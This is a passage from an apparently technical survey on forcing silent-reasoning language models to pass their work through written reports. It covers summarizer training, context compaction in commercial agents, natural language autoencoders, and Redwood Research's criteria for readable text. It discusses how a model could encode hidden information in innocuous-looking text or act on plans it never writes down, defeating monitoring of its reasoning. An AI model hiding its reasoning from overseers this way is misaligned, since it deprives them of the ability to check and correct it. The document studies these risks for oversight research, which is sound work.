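In mathematics, the 4B solver scored 6.1 points higher with the trained summarizer than with uninterrupted reasoning. The gain was 4.6 points with the untrained summarizer and 4.2 with Delethink, which was used without its usual training. As with the multiplications, most of the benefit required no special skill at summarizing. Long uninterrupted runs often ended in loops of repeated text, and cutting the context nearly eliminated them for this solver.

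On the puzzles, the quality of the summary mattered much more. An untrained summarizer lowered the solver's Futoshiki score by 11 points compared with no cuts. Training the summarizer recovered those points but added only 0.9 more, which is within the margin of error. On Sokoban, Delethink also scored below uninterrupted reasoning. Cao and Xie found that the tail often lacked things the solver had settled early on, such as how it numbered the squares and where the goals were.

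To see what training had changed, they used fixed programs to extract facts from the reasoning and the summaries. On Futoshiki, the share of facts from the reasoning that appeared in the summary rose from 33% to 57%, and the share of summary items that were missing from the reasoning or contradicted it fell from 12% to 2%. For the 4B solver's mathematics, the share of facts kept rose only from 22% to 27%, but the share of unsupported or contradictory items fell from 30% to 7%. The mathematics summaries apparently improved mainly by including fewer false statements.

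Another comparison keeps the cuts the same and changes only the summarizer's training. Cao and Xie trained one summarizer using only the penalty for exceeding the length limit. Its summaries became much shorter, and accuracy on AIME fell to 48.1%, compared with 59.3% for a summarizer trained with the full reward and 55.3% for an untrained one. So the solver relied on material that the shorter summaries left out.

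The advantage of training the summarizer can disappear if the solver has enough tokens. With the 4B solver and 128,000 tokens per problem, the trained and untrained summarizers tied in mathematics. Cao and Xie suggest that the larger budget lets the solver re-derive what a poor summary left out. On Sokoban and Futoshiki, the trained summarizer still led by 6.6 and 9.4 points.

### Mistakes that survive the cut

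One geometry problem asked for the area of a quadrilateral whose corners are the centers of four circles. The solver had found three centers and was working on the fourth when the software cut the trace. The untrained summary gave coordinates for all four, with the fourth identical to the third. The solver had never derived those coordinates for the fourth center, but it used them in its later reasoning and gave a wrong answer after five summaries and 22,410 tokens.

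The trained summarizer, given the same reasoning, wrote that the fourth center was unfinished. Somewhat inconsistently, it also wrote that the coordinates of the centers were complete, but the solver rechecked the last center and reached the correct area after 8,064 tokens. Cao and Xie chose this example from problems on which training helped a great deal, so it illustrates how a false summary can do damage but is not evidence of how often this happens.

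Errors can also pass through several handovers. Reasoning Cache, another 2026 method that Cao and Xie tested, has a model attempt the whole problem and write notes for its next attempt. On Futoshiki, the notes sometimes included the false conclusion that a puzzle had no solution, and later attempts repeated it. Later attempts could also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Stopping at the first complete answer would have raised the score from about 41% to 49.9%. However, the notes and extra attempts helped overall in mathematics with the 4B solver, where stopping early would have lowered the score from 52.2% to 42.9%.

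Anyone could find the invented fourth center by comparing the summary with the written reasoning. If the solver had not written out its reasoning, there would have been no text to compare the summary with.

### What else reaches the next step

None of these systems makes the report the only memory, since all of them also keep the question in the model's input. Cao and Xie's solver also receives the last 128 tokens word for word, and often more than one summary. In mathematics, the software keeps the first summary and the seven most recent ones. Together with the 128 tokens, these can total 4,224 tokens, which is more than the 4,096-token window that each summary comes from.

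A separate model writes their summaries, so the summaries are not strictly self-reports either. In the runs with the 4B solver, the summarizer starts as a copy of the solver, but training changes it. The summarizer always works from the written trace and has no access to the solver's hidden activations, so it can't report anything the solver worked out without writing it down. If the solver reasoned silently, the summarizer would have almost nothing to read.

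The reward might be easier to adapt to hidden reasoning than the summarizer. It only compares the solver's predictions with and without the earlier reasoning, which could in principle consist of hidden states. The model would then have to write the report itself. InftyThink is closer to this, since its model writes each summary while the activations from that round are still available.

### Context resets in commercial agents

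Coding agents and other commercial systems also run out of context during long tasks. Their developers handle this with compaction, which replaces older messages and tool results with something shorter. People can read the replacement in some companies' systems but not in others.

As of May 2026, Anthropic's compaction feature produces summaries in readable text. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Compaction*, Claude writes a summary once the input exceeds a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default. The software then drops every message before the summary. In the default prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that the summary may replace the raw history and asks for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc."

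A newer guide, Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, recommends that developers request a summary when they want one. The returned block again replaces the messages it summarizes. This resembles a text bottleneck, but developers can add recent messages back after the summary, and an agent may be able to reopen files it saved earlier.

Users also can't check the summary against all the reasoning behind it. Anthropic encrypts the thinking of Claude Fable 5.2 and several related models, so it isn't visible in a transcript.

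OpenAI replaces a model's past reasoning with an encrypted item. As of November 2026, OpenAI's guide, which used GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples, described this item as carrying forward earlier state and reasoning and as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The new context may also include some of the original messages. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes documentation stating that all user messages are kept word for word, while the encrypted item replaces the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and reasoning and preserves the model's "latent understanding".

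The item could contain stored hidden states, as that phrase might suggest, or encrypted text, since OpenAI's guide also calls it a summary. The two would look the same from outside, and the documentation doesn't specify which it is. If the item contains text, OpenAI could read it and test how the model responds to changes, but its customers can do neither. Daniel Vaughan's *Context Compaction Deep Dive* (2026), a blog post about coding agents, reports that OpenAI's own agent, Codex, uses these items, and lists protection against tampering among their purposes. That protection also prevents outsiders from running a perturbation test.

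The Agent Client Protocol's *session compaction* specification, part of a standard for connecting agents to other software, makes a readable summary optional. If an agent supplies one, it should match the summary the agent retained but leave out internal instructions. Users may therefore see most of what the next step receives with some agents and none of it with others.

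## Putting written reports inside a model that reasons silently

InftyThink, Delethink and similar systems all reason in writing. To add reports to a model that reasons silently, a developer has to decide what its later steps can see, and there are three options:

- In a commentary design, the model produces text beside its silent reasoning, and the answer comes from the hidden states.
- In a mixed design, later steps can see both the text and the hidden states.
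- In a text-only design, the software deletes the hidden states, and only the text survives.

Only the text-only design has a text bottleneck. Researchers have published working examples of commentary and mixed designs, but apparently no implementation of a text-only design.

### Commentary beside the silent reasoning

In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to reason silently and to put that reasoning into words. The model reads a question and feeds its top hidden state back as the next input six times, as Coconut does. It then answers from the question and these six vectors. To get an explanation, the software gives the six vectors back to the same model and prompts it to write out the reasoning they encode. The software leaves out the question, so the explanation has to come from the vectors.

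Training minimizes the sum of two losses, one for predicting the correct answer from the question and the vectors, and one for predicting a reference solution from the vectors alone. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way in two stages scored 42.5% on the GSM8K math problems, compared with 30.8% for Coconut. The same model scored 64.1% when trained to write out its reasoning instead, but this took over 150 tokens per question. With only six written tokens, it scored 10.3%.

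The model produces its answer from the question and the vectors, not from the explanations, though the explanations had some influence during training. In a simpler one-stage version, dropping the explanation loss lowered accuracy from 46.3% to 40.3% on the SVAMP arithmetic word problems but changed it by only one point on GSM8K.

It is also unclear how well the explanations describe the silent reasoning. The reference solutions come from the dataset, so training encourages the model to store the standard solution in its vectors whether or not it uses that solution to answer. For a model that also takes images as input, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well the explanations agreed with the final answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.5 for correct answers and 0.25 for wrong ones. They take this gap as a sign that the text contains genuine reasoning, but text that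 only repeated the standard solution would also agree more with correct answers than with wrong ones. Such text would be of little help in finding out why the model had made a mistake.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found a similar pattern without training a model to explain itself. They looked up which words each hidden vector most resembled in Coconut and in CODI, another silent reasoner. On arithmetic problems, these words contained a complete reference solution in 65 to 93% of cases where the model answered correctly, and less often when it answered wrongly. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answers without the silent steps, so an explanation of those steps would describe computation that rarely affected the answer.

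A commentary design can also use two separate models. In *JEPA-Reasoner* (2025), one model produces a chain of hidden vectors and another, the Talker, turns them into tokens. The reasoning model never receives those tokens, so the Talker's text cannot affect the reasoning.

### Text and hidden states together

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, let a model switch between writing and reasoning silently. After each forward pass, a small network uses the hidden state to decide whether the model writes a token. If it does, that token becomes the next input. Otherwise, the hidden state becomes the next input.

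To prepare the training data, the researchers had another model score the importance of each token in ordinary written solutions. They kept the top fifth of the tokens in each reasoning step and replaced each run of other tokens with one silent pass. The model learned from these shortened solutions in stages, with one more step converted each time, and then through reinforcement learning. The tokens it writes contain a larger share of numbers and fewer function words than full written reasoning.

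With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the method averaged 49.1% on four sets of arithmetic problems and used about 9 steps per problem, counting both tokens and silent passes. Full written reasoning reached 52.8% with 24 tokens, and Coconut reached 36.8% with 8 silent passes. On a harder mix of tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher with this method than with full written reasoning (50.8% versus 49.4%) and used less than a third as many steps.

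Each written token becomes the input to the next pass, so the model's later steps depend partly on the text. The choice of tokens also makes some difference. Models trained to write the most important tokens averaged 65.4%, compared with 64.1% for random tokens and 62.1% for the least important ones. Coconut, which writes none, scored 62.0%. But these models were trained separately, and Zhou and colleagues report no experiment in which they changed a written number and checked whether the answer changed, so it isn't clear how far the model relies on what it writes.

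Later steps can also bypass the written reports, because they still have access to the cache entries from the silent passes. The opaque serial depth can therefore grow with the total number of silent passes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaTER*, put all the silent reasoning at the beginning. Their model reasons silently for a few dozen passes and then writes out an ordinary chain of thought. They keep the cache from the silent phase and state that the switch to writing is "not a reset". For training, a stronger model wrote two texts for each of about 70,000 problems, a "solution intuition" of a few sentences on how to approach the problem and a condensed derivation. The trained model learns to replace the intuition with silent passes, about one for every two tokens of the intuition, and then to write the derivation. An additional loss teaches it when to stop reasoning silently.

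A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 80.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.0% for the original model, and used a third fewer tokens. The same training without the silent phase gave 73.3%, a difference of only two of the test's 30 problems.

The chain of thought in this system is thousands of tokens long, and the model probably needs it for most of these problems. But the chain of thought doesn't have to state what the model worked out silently. Any benefit from the silent phase reaches the text through the cache, so the model can act on a plan it never writes down. Li and colleagues did not try having the model write out the intuition at the end of the silent phase and then deleting the cache, which would have made the later steps depend on the written intuition.

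Replacing hidden states with zeros can make later steps seem to depend on them more than they do. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) describes another model that alternates between text and silent blocks. On problems that this model had solved using silent blocks, replacing the hidden vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by 66.7 points, while replacing them with random vectors of the same length lowered it by only 9.5. Random vectors contain no information about the problem, so most of the damage from the zeros must have come from giving the model an abnormal input. A blank report could make a model fail for the same reason, so the failure wouldn't prove that the model was using the report's content.

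### Feeding back only words

*Thinking States*, a method from Google Research, comes closer to a text-only design (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026, *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*). It splits the input into short chunks. After the model processes each chunk, a small decoder reads the model's upper-layer activations and writes a thought in words, or nothing if there is nothing to add. Another small network converts the words into vectors, which the method adds to the inputs for the next chunk.

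For example, the model might read that a coin shows heads, Alice flips it, and then Bob flips it. After Alice's flip, the decoder writes "tails", and the model reads about Bob's flip with that result added to its input. The added vectors come only from the written words, so a result in the upper layers can return to the lower layers only as text.

The training data include the correct thought for each position. During training, the model receives these thoughts instead of its own, so gradients don't have to pass through text it has generated. A model with half a billion parameters, trained on sequences of up to 10 coin flips, correctly answered 98.4% of sequences with up to 100 flips. A model trained to answer directly got 54.7%, barely better than guessing, and one trained to write a chain of thought got 12.4%. On grade-school mathematics, however, the method scored 42.2%, which is above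 Coconut's 32.7% but well below the 60.5% for written reasoning.

The model probably relies on its written thoughts to solve the coin problems, because it can't track a long series of flips without them. But it still has access to the original input and the cache from earlier chunks. It also writes its thoughts after every few tokens of input, so these experiments don't show how well a model can report on a long silent segment.

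### The text-only design step by step

A text-only design would run as follows:

1. The software gives the model its instructions, any part of the task that is to stay in view, and the latest report if there is one.
2. The model runs a silent segment, for example 50 passes, feeding its hidden state back as the next input each time.
3. The model writes a report of limited length. At this stage it can still use the hidden states from the segment.
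4. The software saves the words of the report and deletes everything else from the segment. This includes the hidden vectors, the cache, and the report's own cache entries.
5. The software starts the model again with the instructions and the report, and computes all activations afresh from the text.
6. The model repeats these steps until it writes an answer in place of a report.

Suppose the task is to add 15 numbers and a segment has room for five additions. If the next segment can still see the list, a report such as "The first five add up to 241" is enough for it to continue. If the software removes the list, the report must also include the other ten numbers. This makes the report longer, but removing the list prevents the next segment from redoing the first five additions.

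The developer also has to decide when the model should report. The simplest option is to have it report after a fixed number of passes. Zhao and colleagues tried to teach their model when to end its silent reasoning, found this very hard, and settled on a fixed number. The stopping loss in *LaTER* and the small network that Zhou and colleagues use are alternatives. However, a model that decides when to report could postpone its reports, so a text-only design would still need a hard limit on segment length.

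The parts of this design already exist separately. InftyThink restarts a model from its own summaries, Coconut reasons silently, and Zhao and colleagues' model writes text from its silent vectors alone. If their system deleted the vectors and their cache after writing the text, the model would have to answer from the text alone. Its accuracy would then depend on how much of the useful content in the vectors reached the text, which nobody has measured.

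### Training the writer

Deleting everything except the reports doesn't guarantee that a model will write useful ones. It has to learn which results the next segment needs. This is difficult to train because the reader sees only the tokens that the software picks, and a tiny change in the writer's probabilities usually leaves the chosen token the same. The training software therefore can't directly calculate how such a change would affect the reader's error.

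Reinforcement learning avoids this problem through trial and error. Viteri and colleagues used it for the writer in Markovian training. However, each whole report gets a single score, so the model needs many attempts to learn which words mattered.

The silent passes don't prevent this kind of training. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* points out that only the choice of text is random and that the silent vectors are determined by the text before them, so the training software can replay them exactly. A developer could therefore use ordinary gradients within a segment, running from the report's words back through the silent passes that led to them, and use reinforcement learning for the report's effect on later segments.

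The alternative is to pass gradients through the text itself. Instead of choosing one token, the software gives the reader a weighted average of the vectors for all possible tokens:

e = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i and eᵢ is its vector. The reader's error now changes smoothly with every probability. If g is the gradient of the error with respect to e, a small increase δ in pᵢ changes the error by about δ(g · eᵢ). Training can therefore correct the writer precisely at each word position, which makes learning much more efficient.

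But the correction depends only on whether a token's vector points in a useful direction, not on what the token means. For example, the writer might give "B" a probability of 0.90, "A" 0.07 and "C" 0.03. A person shown the most likely word sees "B", but the reader receives the whole mixture, and training could teach it to interpret the 0.07 as the difference between two prices. The printed word would then be a poor guide to what the writer passed on. Even if the software later goes back to single tokens, the model may have learned to use them for whatever helped the reader during training.

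Redwood Research rules out gradients through text because it expects them to change what the tokens represent in ways humans can't read. Reinforcement learning poses this risk too, but Redwood considers it much smaller, because the search mostly stays among texts like those the model learned to write from human examples.

That protection depends on where training starts. A model that already writes sensible reports can improve them without leaving ordinary language, so a developer would probably begin by training it to imitate example reports, as InftyThink does. Good examples are harder to find for silent work, because no transcript of that work exists. The reference solutions that Zhao and colleagues used are a substitute, but they teach the model to describe a standard method that may not be the one it used.

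### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models that translate a hidden activation into words and back. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed it at Anthropic to help people inspect Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One model, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector, usually from about two thirds of the way through the model under study, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that description and outputs an estimate of the vector. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the vector came from.

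Training aims to make the reconstructed vector ĥ as close as possible to the original h. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, so no gradients pass through the text. Its reward is higher when its description leads to a smaller error.

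This objective doesn't require readable text. In early experiments, both models started as plain copies, and in some runs the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. After the training on summaries, the FVE was 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Keeping the text readable evidently depended on the starting point as well as on avoiding gradients through the text.

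The descriptions contain real information about the model. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

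Replacing the activation outright with the vector from the edited description changed the rhyme in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 but not in Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter most at another layer, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. A text-only design would need text good enough to replace all of a model's hidden states, which is far more than one description of one activation.

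*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal things that the model doesn't report when asked. One task was to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B about this and other attributes of documents, wording the questions in 32 ways. With nearly every wording, it answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its activations than from the documents.

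However, the descriptions contain many false statements. For example, a description of an activation from a text on Korean history named a source that the text never mentioned. The rate of these errors hardly changed during training. Deleting true statements from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

A poor description can therefore still get a good reconstruction score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system by Chalnev, whose descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear classifiers were still better at determining what the activations represented. Choosing among 1,000 candidates takes only about 10 bits of information, which a description can supply through details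 that have little to do with what the model is computing. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same distinction.

Normally, the model under study never sees an NLA's descriptions, so they don't affect its answers. Redwood considers what would happen if the descriptions became part of the model's reasoning.

### A silent reasoner that passes every step through text

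The hard case is Redwood's system that converts its activations into a long block of text and back after every pass. To build it, a developer trains an NLA on a pretrained model's final-layer activations and inserts the NLA between passes. The developer then trains the whole system with reinforcement learning to produce correct answers.

If only the text passes between steps, this system meets all three conditions for a load-bearing report, and no long chain of computation separates one text from the next. By those standards, it would be safer than a model that reports every 50 passes.

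But if the reconstruction is nearly perfect, the system does the same computation as Coconut, and the text is only a transcription of its hidden state. Redwood points out that a developer could remove the translation steps as a "performance optimization" without changing how the system behaves. A reader would see all the information that passes from one step to the next, but might understand no more from the text than from the vectors.

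Later steps can therefore depend entirely on a report that people can't read. The argument for relying on reports also assumes that the words mean the same thing to the model reading them as they do to a person, and that assumption fails in this system. Training rewards the verbalizer for text from which the reconstructor can recover a vector, and plain English may not be the best code for that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw runs with garbled text, which shows that the verbalizer can depart from plain English in practice.

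Present NLAs are still some way from the hard case, since even the best leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained. Using them this way would also take too much compute, because at 500 tokens per activation, 50 passes would require 25,000 tokens. The main reason to build such a system would be to satisfy a rule requiring text between steps, and Redwood uses the example to show why the rule has to specify what kind of text counts.

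### What counts as readable text

Redwood sets four conditions that text must meet before it counts as a break in a model's hidden reasoning:

1. The model must have learned to produce the text by imitating material that people can understand. This can include computer code and images, as well as text from other models that meet the same conditions.
2. The model must use only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few with a fixed function, such as marking the end of a text. This rules out hidden vectors, mixtures of tokens, and newly invented symbols.
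3. Developers must not change the model so that it treats the tokens as a different type of data.
4. Training must not pass gradients through the tokens.

The hard case fails the third condition because its training directly optimizes the text to encode hidden states. Redwood thinks the fourth condition is probably redundant, but lists it separately because gradients are especially likely to make text lose its ordinary meaning.

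These conditions concern how developers build and train a model, not how its text turns out. The text still qualifies even if ordinary reinforcement learning gradually makes the model's reasoning unintelligible. Redwood accepts this because it wants a standard that a company can apply before training starts. So the conditions are useful for comparing architectures, but they can't show that a particular model's reports are readable.

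Redwood also discusses several other standards. One would add to the four conditions a limit on how much text a model can produce in a single pass. A sentence at a time seems acceptable to Redwood, but 10,000 tokens does not. The limit would exclude the hard case and some models that write large amounts of text in parallel, though Redwood doesn't expect it to make much difference at present. A tight limit could also backfire by encouraging a model to pack hidden information into its words, but Redwood is unsure how strong this argument is.

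A limit on the number of bits could also replace all four conditions. It would be easier to apply, since nobody would have to judge how a model interprets its tokens. But a model that reasoned in invented symbols would satisfy it. The limit would also need special rules for caches, because one pass could store thousands of bits that later passes merely read out one token at a time.

Another simple standard would be to ban gradients through text and require nothing else. This would not exclude the hard case, since NLAs train without such gradients. Redwood objects that the ban would be hard to apply to new training methods that don't resemble gradient descent, and that designs like Coconut might work well even without gradients between passes.

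A standard could instead require the text to remain legible, which is closer to what people want. Redwood weakly opposes this because it would give companies a reason to train a model's reasoning to look like clean English, which could make the reasoning less honest. Companies also couldn't know in advance whether a model would meet this requirement. Requiring the text to be an honest account of the model's thinking would be better in principle, but even harder to judge.

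The last proposal is to require that a model work equally well after another system paraphrases its reasoning. Current NLA descriptions mostly pass a similar test, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduces the FVE only slightly. Redwood objects that companies can test this only after training. It also objects that a developer could train a model to encode arbitrary data in sentences whose surface meaning survives a paraphrase but is unrelated to the model's thoughts.

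A text-only design could probably meet Redwood's four conditions if the model started from ordinary language training, used its normal vocabulary, and learned to write reports through reinforcement learning. But adapting Cao and Xie's reward to silent reasoning would train the model to encode its hidden states in the report, which is close to what the third condition forbids. Rewarding the model for solving the task would put less direct pressure on it to copy its hidden states into the report, but would also give it no reason to mention anything the next segment doesn't need.

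## What the bottleneck costs in capability

A text-only design loses everything that the writer has worked out but not put into its report. Nobody has measured the total cost, because nobody has published such a model. However, the cost has five parts, and related systems give some idea of each:

1. The writer leaves out information that later steps could have used.
2. A report may name one candidate solution when the hidden state still held several.
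3. Writing reports takes tokens and time.
4. The software throws away cached work and has to recompute some of it.
5. Training is harder because gradients don't pass through sampled text.

### Information that never reaches the words

A hidden vector can store far more bits than a token, so a report can leave out information from the hidden reasoning. This reduces capability only if later steps need the missing information. How much capability is lost therefore depends on the task, the length of the report, and how well the model predicts what later steps will need.

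The full-bandwidth transformer provides a fairly clean test because its hidden feedback can be switched off without changing the weights. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison on their one-billion-parameter models after instruction tuning:

| Task | 200B training tokens, feedback off | Feedback on | 400B training tokens, feedback off | Feedback on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.5% | 67.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |
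| MATH-500 | 43.8% | 45.6% | 45.4% | 49.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.5% | 45.1% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38.4% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 41.4% |

Feedback added between 0.7 and 3.6 points. In another 400B run, with a training schedule that used less compute, feedback lowered the MATH-500 score by 0.6. With feedback off, the models did about as well as standard transformers trained on the same number of tokens, so a weak baseline didn't skew the comparison.

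The cache stayed in place throughout, so these figures measure only the effect of closing the route from the top of the stack to the bottom. A text-only design closes that route once per report instead of at every token, which should reduce the capability loss, but it also deletes the cache, which should increase it.

### Several candidates in one vector

*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of silent reasoning in chess, explains why hidden vectors might be better than words for search. A vector doesn't have to settle on one word, so in principle it can represent several plausible next steps at once. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) cites a theoretical result that supports this, on the problem of whether one point in a network can be reached from another. The number of silent steps needed grows in proportion to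 the size of the problem, while the number of written steps would grow with its square. If models search this way, a report that names only the leading candidate leaves later steps without the others.

There is little evidence that pretrained models use mixed inputs to consider several answers at once. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, first examined Soft Thinking, a method that gives an ordinary model a weighted mixture of token vectors as its next input. In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, they replaced individual mixtures with their most likely token and compared the hidden states with and without the replacement. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. However, the mixtures were already close to single tokens on average. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about the same as a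 96-to-4 split between two tokens. When a mixture did give substantial weight to several tokens, they were mostly prepositions or punctuation marks rather than competing answers.

They then used the Coconut method to fine-tune four models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories ("Every dax is a wug"). Coconut's developers had designed the puzzles to reward parallel search. Removing all the silent steps lowered accuracy by at most one point. In GPT-2, the smallest of the four, the final answer already dominated the hidden states at the first step, so the model had apparently found it while reading the question.

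Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the search-like pattern reported for Coconut in a model that had learned filler tokens but no hidden feedback. In their Coconut model, removing the silent steps barely changed accuracy on the logic puzzles (98.0% to 97.8%) but lowered it on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%. Although the model needed its silent steps for arithmetic, a single step rarely contained more than one recognizable intermediate result.

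Models trained from scratch to reason silently are the main exception. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers this way on a simplified ProsQA. A two-layer model solved 94.5% of the puzzles with its silent steps and 13.8% without them. Its hidden states gave weight to several possible next steps. Widening the vectors helped much more than adding layers, as expected if these possible steps have to share space in a vector.

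Other positive results show that the hidden states contain alternatives, but not that the model uses them. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied yes-or-no questions on which a model's answer varied between attempts. A probe of the hidden states found support for both answers until the last step, although the model's output probabilities favored one answer early on. Fan and colleagues' model assigned a higher probability to numbers from valid solutions it had never seen than to random numbers. However, *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which Coconut and CODI gained nothing from training on several valid solutions per problem.

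A report can list alternatives, such as "B is cheapest, then A". The capability lost to the bottleneck therefore depends on how many candidates the model is still considering and whether they fit in the report. Current evidence suggests the loss is small for a pretrained model adapted to silent reasoning, but it could be larger for a model that learned to reason silently from the start.

### Time spent writing and rereading

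A model has to write its reports one token at a time, which slows it down. Fan and colleagues measured the delay in a three-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics. Writing out the reasoning as compact equations took 339 milliseconds per problem, while their silent method took 133. Writing it in full sentences took nearly three times as long, at 964 milliseconds, while the silent method took 141. The model trained on full sentences was also slightly less accurate than the one trained on equations (68.4% compared with 71.5%). Terse reports would save time, but they may be harder for a person to follow.

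Faster reasoning saves little time overall if the answer is long. Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason silently before it wrote code. The reasoning became about 42 times faster, but overall throughput rose by only 9.2%, presumably because writing the program took most of the time.

The reader must also recompute the report's activations from its text. This adds computation but little delay, since a standard transformer can process all the words in parallel. The software can keep the cache for the instructions and the task, because it was computed before the hidden reasoning began and contains none of it.

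In a full-bandwidth model, rereading takes a little more work because each input also depends on the previous hidden state. Wang and colleagues found that three parallel passes over the text of a MATH-500 solution rebuilt the model's cache to within about 1.2%. With the rebuilt cache, the model's most likely next token was unchanged at 99.88% of positions.

In a Coconut-style model, the cache of the silent passes is permanently discarded, so later steps can't recover a detail that the report left out as unimportant. How much this reduces capability depends on how often later steps need such details, and nobody has measured that for silent reasoning.

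### Harder training

Gradients from the reader's mistakes can't pass back through the report, so the writer has to learn largely by trial and error. The closest measurement is in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026), which estimates how many separate blocks of layers one looped block is worth. A block used r times counted as about r^φ separate blocks, with φ = 0.46. When training sent gradients through only the last few loops, φ fell to 0.38, so four loops were worth about 1.7 blocks instead of 1.9. Cutting gradients at a report may do more damage, because the writer also has to choose words.

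However, uninterrupted silent reasoning is hard to train too. A conventional transformer can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, but hidden feedback makes each position depend on the one before it. Wang and colleagues approximated the feedback with two or three parallel passes over each text. Training on only one- and two-pass batches made the model unstable over longer stretches, and replacing 3% of the batches with three-pass ones fixed this. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists the loss of parallel training as a main reason to expect companies to keep using written reasoning. A text bottleneck at least limits the sequential chain to one segment, which might make training more stable.

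Written examples also help a model learn to reason silently. Fan and colleagues trained each silent position to predict a token of a written solution, which raised accuracy from 63.3% to 70.0%. Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026) point out in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* that when silent steps gradually replace written ones, the model can predict the next step from the written steps that remain, so training does little to make it use the silent ones.

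Longer segments probably make this worse. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that as loops replace more of the written steps, the text shows only every Lth state of the computation, where L is the number of loops. This may leave the model with too little to learn from. If so, a report every 500 passes would be harder to learn than one every 50.

### What silent reasoning gains at equal compute

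If a model with reports performs at least as well as one that writes out all its reasoning, the bottleneck can't reduce performance by more than the advantage uninterrupted silent reasoning has over written reasoning. That advantage is a useful upper estimate of the loss, though the actual loss could be larger if the report writer is poorly trained.

In the systems tested so far, silent reasoning has mainly saved time, without consistently improving accuracy. On GSM8K, an earlier method matched written reasoning at GPT-2's size (42.6% versus 42.7%) but trailed it by 9.2 points in the three-billion-parameter Llama. Fan and colleagues' method came within 1.5 points of written reasoning on GSM8K and beat it by an average of 1.8 points on three other arithmetic sets.

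Even that comparison favors silent reasoning, because it uses more compute. Fan and colleagues' model loops six times over 150 positions, which makes at least 900 position updates. The written solutions rarely exceed 150 tokens, so the silent method does at least six times as much arithmetic. It is faster only because most of this runs in parallel. In Grau García and colleagues' programming tests, silent and written reasoning were practically tied, at 63.6% and 63.2%. More loops didn't help a simpler version of their model, whose score fell from 63.1% with two loops to 61.7% with eight.

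The largest gain from silent computation comes from *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trained seven-billion-parameter programming models on 18 trillion tokens. Using two loops instead of one raised the share of real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified that the model could fix from 43.0% to 64.4%. But the second loop roughly doubles the computation per token, so a larger or deeper conventional model might have gained as much. A third loop lowered the score to 27.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to the way their design shifts the hidden states by one position between loops, so it may not occur in other looped models.

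Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, compared models with and without loops at equal compute. They added loops to Qwen models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters during a short round of further training, and trained identical models without loops. To equalize compute, they let the unlooped models write longer answers. At 0.8 billion parameters, the looped model still scored higher on grade-school and competition mathematics, 48.0% to 45.1%. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, the loop brought no significant gain, even without adjusting for its extra compute.

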